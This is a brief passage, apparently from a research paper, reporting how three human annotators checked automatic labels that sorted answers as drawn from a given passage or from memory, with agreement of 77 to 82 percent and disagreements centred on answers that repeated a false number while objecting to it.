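Three annotators judged 120 of the corrected cases. Each agreed with the automatic labels 77 to 82 percent of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Most disagreements involved answers that repeated the false number from the passage while objecting to it. The automatic method labeled these answers as based on the passage, but the annotators thought they came from memory.
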